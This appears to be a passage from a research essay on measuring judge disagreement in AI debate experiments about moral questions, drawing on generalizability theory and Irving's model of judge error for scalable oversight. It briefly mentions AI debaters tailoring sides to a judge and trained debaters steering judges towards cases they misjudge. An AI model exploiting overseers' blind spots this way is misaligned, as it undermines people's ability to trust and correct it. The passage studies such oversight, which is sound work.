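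Demographic groups are a poor substitute for this information. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025), an AI model read examples of people's answers and wrote short descriptions of their values. On four large datasets, the descriptions preserved more than 70% of the information in the examples that helped predict other answers. They were more informative than demographics on four of the five datasets that included both, although combining the two generally worked best. So an experimenter who divides judges by nationality or age alone may put people with very different values in the same group.

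An experimenter can assign values to an AI judge in the prompt, but should check that the judge applies them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate* told AI judges to answer from an assigned perspective, but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. The researchers warn that judges may have found these instructions contradictory, so some changes of verdict may reflect how a judge balanced the instructions rather than a real change of belief.

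Inferring judges' values from the verdicts those values are supposed to explain is a bad way to measure them, because luck can then look like a difference in values. Suppose twenty judges decide Ana's case by tossing coins, and the experimenter puts everyone who picked the memorial in one group and everyone else in another. Judges in the same group agree perfectly and the two groups disagree completely, even though the coins decided every verdict.

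More sophisticated methods can have the same problem. Cultural consensus theory, from anthropology, estimates a group's shared answers when there is no answer key. *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI* (2024) compares this to writing the key to a test while marking it. The version in *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) scores each person by how closely their answers follow the group's pattern of agreement, then gives higher scorers more influence over the key. Some versions allow several keys, which could reveal unexpected groups. But if half the judges favour whoever speaks last, the method might give them their own key and hide the bias. To avoid this, the experimenter should form the groups using one set of questions and test them on another.

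### A crossed experiment

In a crossed design, every judge gives a verdict under every condition, so the experimenter can change one thing at a time. For moral debates, it could work like this:

1. Write questions that make clear whose conduct they are about, and state any facts that judges might otherwise assume differently.
2. Use separate short cases to measure the judges' values, and divide the judges into groups.
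3. For each debate question, predict which answer each group's values support, and publish the predictions.
4. Run simultaneous debates and keep the transcripts fixed.
5. Have every judge read every transcript in both orders, then read each version again.

The debaters shouldn't know anything about the judges. Otherwise, they might write different arguments for each group, much as the models in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* chose sides to suit the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate* recorded its judges' beliefs but kept them from the debaters.

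With 40 judges and 100 questions, this design produces 16,000 verdicts. AI judges can produce that many independently because each reading can start with no memory of the others. People remember earlier debates, which may affect how they judge later ones, so *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate* gave each participant only one. An experimenter could instead assign each person one order at random. This would show whether the order shifts a group's verdicts overall but, as with position bias, not how many individual verdicts it reverses.

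Some cheaper designs don't measure disagreement between judges. In *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026), five AI judges scored the answers of five models. When one randomly chosen judge scored everything, the top-ranked model differed from the full panel's choice 51% of the time. Rotating the judges so that each scored the same number of answers reduced this to 20% at the same cost. Rotation works well for estimating a panel's average score, but an experimenter studying moral debates needs to know how often two judges disagree about the same transcript, so some transcripts must go to both judges.

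It also makes sense to test the judges before the debate protocol. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) recommends checking whether an AI judge is consistent across different prompts before comparing it with people. If a judge changes its verdict whenever someone rewords the instructions, the experimenter should replace it before concluding that the debate is at fault.

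### An invented example

Suppose the experiment has two equal-sized groups of judges, one that puts promises first and one that puts welfare first. They answer 100 yes-or-no questions, with the following invented results.

| Comparison | Verdicts that differ |
|---|---|
| Same judge, same debate, read again | 6% |
| Same judge, order of arguments swapped | 14% |
| Two judges from the same group, same order | 20% |
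| Two judges from different groups, same order | 45% |

If two sets of verdicts on the same questions are judged against the same correct answers and differ on a fraction d of the questions, their average accuracy is at most 1 − d/2, as shown earlier. The ceiling therefore depends on whose verdicts share the same correct answers.

| What has one correct answer? | Largest relevant figure | Ceiling on average accuracy |
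|---|---|---|
| Each question, for all judges | 45% | 77.5% |
| Each question, for each group | 20% | 90% |
| Each question, for each judge | 14% | 93% |

For a realist who thinks every question has one correct answer, all four figures are evidence of error, and the 77.5% ceiling applies. Constructivists and agent relativists should use the same ceiling if the questions are about what Ana ought to do and her standpoint or standards determine the answers.

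An appraiser relativist who thinks groups set the standards can accept much of the 45% as a difference of standpoint, but not the 20%, the 14% or the 6%. If the questions are about the judge's own conduct, a constructivist can count the 20% as error only where the questionnaire gives good reason to think that members of a group should agree. The constructivist still counts the 14% and the 6% as faults, except where the question is a tie or the judge's values really changed between readings.

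The predictions make a stricter test possible. Suppose the judges' values led the experimenter to expect the groups to differ on 30 questions and agree on 70. Pairs from different groups turn out to disagree 80% of the time on the first set and 30% on the second:

0.30 × 80% + 0.70 × 30% = 24% + 21% = 45%

The predictions were useful, since the groups disagreed much more often where they were predicted to. But almost half of the disagreement came from questions where both groups' values seemed to support the same answer. Unless the predictions were wrong, even a relativist would have to say that those 21 percentage points of disagreement involve error.

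Agreement can also be a mistake. On the 30 questions where the groups should have differed, their verdicts matched 20% of the time, and in each match one judge gave an answer that their own group's values didn't support. The groups' average accuracy by their own standards is therefore at most 90% on these questions. It is at most 85% on the other 70, which makes the overall maximum 86.5%.

A developer can no longer explain away every possible result. If the groups had disagreed on 45% of both sets of questions, the recorded values would not have predicted where they disagreed, so the developer couldn't have used those values to explain the disagreement.

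### Generalizability theory

Generalizability theory is a statistical method for finding where the variation in measurements comes from. It divides measurement error between sources such as the raters, the test questions and the occasion (*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, 2025), whereas older methods lump all the error together. Education researchers have used it to study how reliably people and computers mark essays.

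In the invented example, judges from different groups disagree 45% of the time. Six percentage points of this are repeat noise, the disagreement that would occur even if the same judge read the debate twice. Using a different judge from the same group adds 14 points, and choosing that judge from the other group adds another 25. So repeat noise accounts for about 13% of the disagreement, differences within groups for 31%, and differences between groups for 56%. Both judges in each pair read the arguments in the same order, so order doesn't contribute to this total. In a separate measurement, swapping the order adds eight points to repeat noise.

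Before calling any of this error, the experimenter has to decide what the experiment is measuring. In generalizability theory, this is the "object of measurement", and the conditions that vary around it are "facets". In *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), for example, the object is an item paired with an observation, and the facets are the AI model and the prompt. For a realist studying moral debates, the object is the question and the judge's group is a facet, so the 25 points are error. For an appraiser relativist, the object is the question paired with a group's standards, so differences between groups can be part of the result. Both use the same calculation, which doesn't determine the choice of object.

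The usual statistical model also needs to change. Zhu and colleagues represent a score as the panel's average plus separate effects for the item, the answer and the judge, and a remainder. The judge's effect is a general tendency to score high or low. With one judge and one answer per item, differences between judges accounted for more than 94% of the variance in final benchmark scores, because adding items averages out the other effects but not the judge's.

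Moral values would mostly appear in how a judge's verdicts vary from question to question. Ben favours the side that keeps a promise when one is at stake, but he doesn't favour the same side in every debate. An experimenter should therefore estimate this variation separately for each group, using repeated readings to distinguish it from noise. If a judge leans towards "yes" on every subject, a bias in the answer format is a more likely explanation than an unusual set of values.

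Two limits remain however much data we collect. Zhu and colleagues measure each judge against the panel's average, so their method can't detect a bias that all the judges share. Higashi adds that dividing up variance shows how large the differences between people are, but not what they consist of. The groups might differ by 25 points because of their values, or because people who put promises first also happen to prefer a particular style of argument.

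### Follow-up checks

After finding where judges disagree, the experimenter settles any factual disputes behind the disagreement, such as whether the relief charity can deliver the food, and asks the judges for new verdicts.

Suppose supplying the missing information reduces disagreement between groups from 45% to 35%. The lack of that information probably explains those ten points, and realists and relativists can both treat it as a problem. A comparison group should answer again without any new information, because some verdicts will change anyway.

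Next, the experimenter can ask judges whether they still endorse their verdicts after reading the other side's reasons. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) used this method to separate mistakes from legitimate differences in interpretation. Four people read 500 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. They could choose more than one answer, and briefly explained each one. At least a month later, they reviewed everyone's answers and explanations, including their own, with names removed, and decided which ones made sense.

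In one pair, the first sentence said that a newspaper might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents per preprint, and the second said that preprints can cost as much as $5. One person had answered that the second sentence followed from the first, and another that it contradicted the first. Both later rejected their own explanations. Two others had answered that it neither followed from the first nor contradicted it, because you can't infer a maximum price from a minimum, and they stood by their explanations.

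In the second round, people endorsed 88.6% of their own explanations. Removing the rest raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.50, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is about what chance would produce. Some of the disagreement had been error, but much remained among answers that people still accepted on reflection.

For moral debates, Ben would explain his verdict in a sentence or two and later see the reasons of judges from both groups. If he withdraws his verdict because he had missed that the memorial could wait a year, he has found a mistake by his own standards. If he understands Chloe's reasons and still puts the promise first, a difference in values becomes more plausible. Neither result is conclusive, because he could keep a bad verdict out of pride or abandon a good one because most other judges disagreed. Showing him equally many reasons from each side, without saying how many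 people gave them, would reduce the pressure to conform.

It matters that Ben himself reviews his answer. Agreement rose to 0.69 when Weber-Genzel and colleagues kept only the explanations that most of the other participants accepted, but on moral questions a rule like that could remove a verdict just because most of the panel had different values. A realist might still want to know what the others thought, since Ben could be wrong in a way he will never recognise. Under Humean constructivism, his endorsement after reflection is better evidence when the question is about his own conduct, though he can still be mistaken about what his values imply.

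### Testing the protocol and the moral theory together

Even with these checks, what the results show depends partly on which view of ethics is correct. Truth is *shared* if each question has one correct answer for all judges, and *relative* if each group has its own. A protocol is *sound* if it usually leads judges to the correct verdict by the relevant standard. Suppose members of each group mostly agree, and the groups disagree mainly where the experimenter predicted. The likelihoods below are invented probabilities of this result under each hypothesis.

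| Hypothesis | Probability before | Likelihood of the result | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared truth, sound protocol | 25% | 0.1 | 5.9% |
| Shared truth, unsound protocol | 25% | 0.4 | 23.5% |
| Relative truth, sound protocol | 25% | 0.8 | 47.1% |
| Relative truth, unsound protocol | 25% | 0.4 | 23.5% |

Because the four hypotheses start out equally likely, the final probability of each is its likelihood divided by 1.7, the sum of all four likelihoods. The probability that the protocol is sound rises only from 50% to 53%. But the same result should lead someone certain that truth is shared to lower it to 20% (0.1 out of 0.5), and someone certain that truth is relative to raise it to 67% (0.8 out of 1.2).

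The probability of relative truth rises much more, from 50% to 71%. A realist would find it strange for an experiment on AI debates to be such strong evidence about the nature of morality, and could dispute the likelihoods in two places.

The likelihood of 0.4 for shared truth and an unsound protocol may be too low, because the recorded values could predict people's mistakes just as well as their correct verdicts. If Ben's upbringing makes him overrate promises, his questionnaire will show that he puts promises first, and he will get Ana's case wrong in the way it predicts. Raising this likelihood to 0.8 reduces the overall probability that the protocol is sound to 43%.

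Realists who don't expect convergence, such as Enoch and McGrath, could also object to the likelihood of 0.1. A protocol might be right about most questions and still leave many people wrong about the hardest ones. If this likelihood is raised to 0.4 and the others keep their original values, the probability of a sound protocol is 60% overall, and exactly 50% given shared truth. A realist who defines "sound" as correct 95% of the time can't raise this objection if the judges disagree on 45% of the questions, because the judges' average accuracy is then at most 77.5%.

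Evidence that both sides interpret the same way is more useful for testing the protocol. Suppose a second experiment finds that swapping the order changes hardly any more verdicts than a repeat reading does. Suppose also that this result is three times as likely with a sound protocol as with an unsound one, whichever view of truth is right. Starting from the original results, the probability that the protocol is sound rises from 20% to 43% given shared truth, and from 67% to 86% given relative truth. The two sides still disagree, but both have more confidence in the protocol. The calculation assumes that the two results are independent under each hypothesis, which may not be true if the same judges produced both.

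### Measuring judge error without an answer key

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, describes a model of judge error developed at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation. Let H be the human judge, who gives each possible answer to a question with some probability. The model assumes that

H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from a distribution μ.

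Nobody needs to know which questions those are. Irving proposes a debate in which Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it. Bob is allowed to replace the judge's answers on up to a fraction ε of questions. When both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win only if her argument survives whichever answers he changes. If her case for the memorial depends entirely on the judge agreeing that the dead can be wronged, Bob may be able to defeat it by changing that one answer. A case with several independent supports is harder to defeat.

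*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* also penalises fragile arguments. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it. If Alice says 50 do, a single error would reverse the result, so Bob can object that her argument is too sensitive. If she says two thirds do but the claim is false, at least a quarter of the papers she cites don't support it. Bob then has a good chance of finding one of these by checking a few at random.

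*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* represents human judgment as a function that gives one yes-or-no answer to each question, so its protocol can't represent a case in which Ben and Chloe give opposite answers and are both right. One solution would be to run the protocol once for each standpoint, with a different function each time. Ben would then be in error if his answer didn't follow from his own standpoint, and he and Chloe could have different values of ε.

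UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* research agenda makes the stronger assumption that the quality of an AI system's output is knowable, at least in theory. It lists "moral blind spots" alongside limited attention and cognitive biases as sources of judge error. Counting blind spots as errors makes sense if there is one moral truth, but if moral truth depends on standpoint, we also need to know whose standards make something a blind spot. The agenda also calls for experiments on whether small changes to a protocol's inputs greatly change its results. Swapping the order of the arguments would be one such change.

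In a comment on Irving's post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could verify ε by experiment when many of the questions have no source of correct answers. Irving replied that researchers can sometimes get more accurate answers by spending more, for example on teams of experts with plenty of time, and compare these with the judge's. Otherwise, he said, they can increase ε until the protocol becomes too strict for the AI system to make progress on its task, then reduce it slightly, though he admitted that this option "isn't amazing".

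Both replies are harder to apply to moral questions. Suppose two teams with different values each spend a year on Ana's case and end up further apart. To measure Ben's error using their answers, the experimenter must decide whether one team is wrong or each is right by its own standards. It would be easier to compare Ben with a team of careful people who share his values, though this would miss any mistake they all share. Adjusting ε by progress requires a way to recognise progress, which researchers may have for a coding project but not for advice about promises.

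The crossed experiment only partly answers Dai's question, because the model requires an upper limit on error and disagreement gives only a lower limit. In the invented example, average error is at least 22.5% if all judges share one truth and at least 10% if each group has its own. A developer who claimed that judges were wrong on at most 5% of these questions would therefore be mistaken in either case.

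The result also applies only to the kind of questions the experimenter chose. Irving distinguishes between the questions people normally encounter and those that trained debaters put to the judge. Judges might be right about nearly all ordinary promises, while debaters learn to steer them towards unusual cases that judges often get wrong. Bowkis and colleagues raise a similar concern about AI-generated research, where optimisation skews the errors towards those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. An experimenter should therefore repeat the test after training, using questions from the trained systems' debates.
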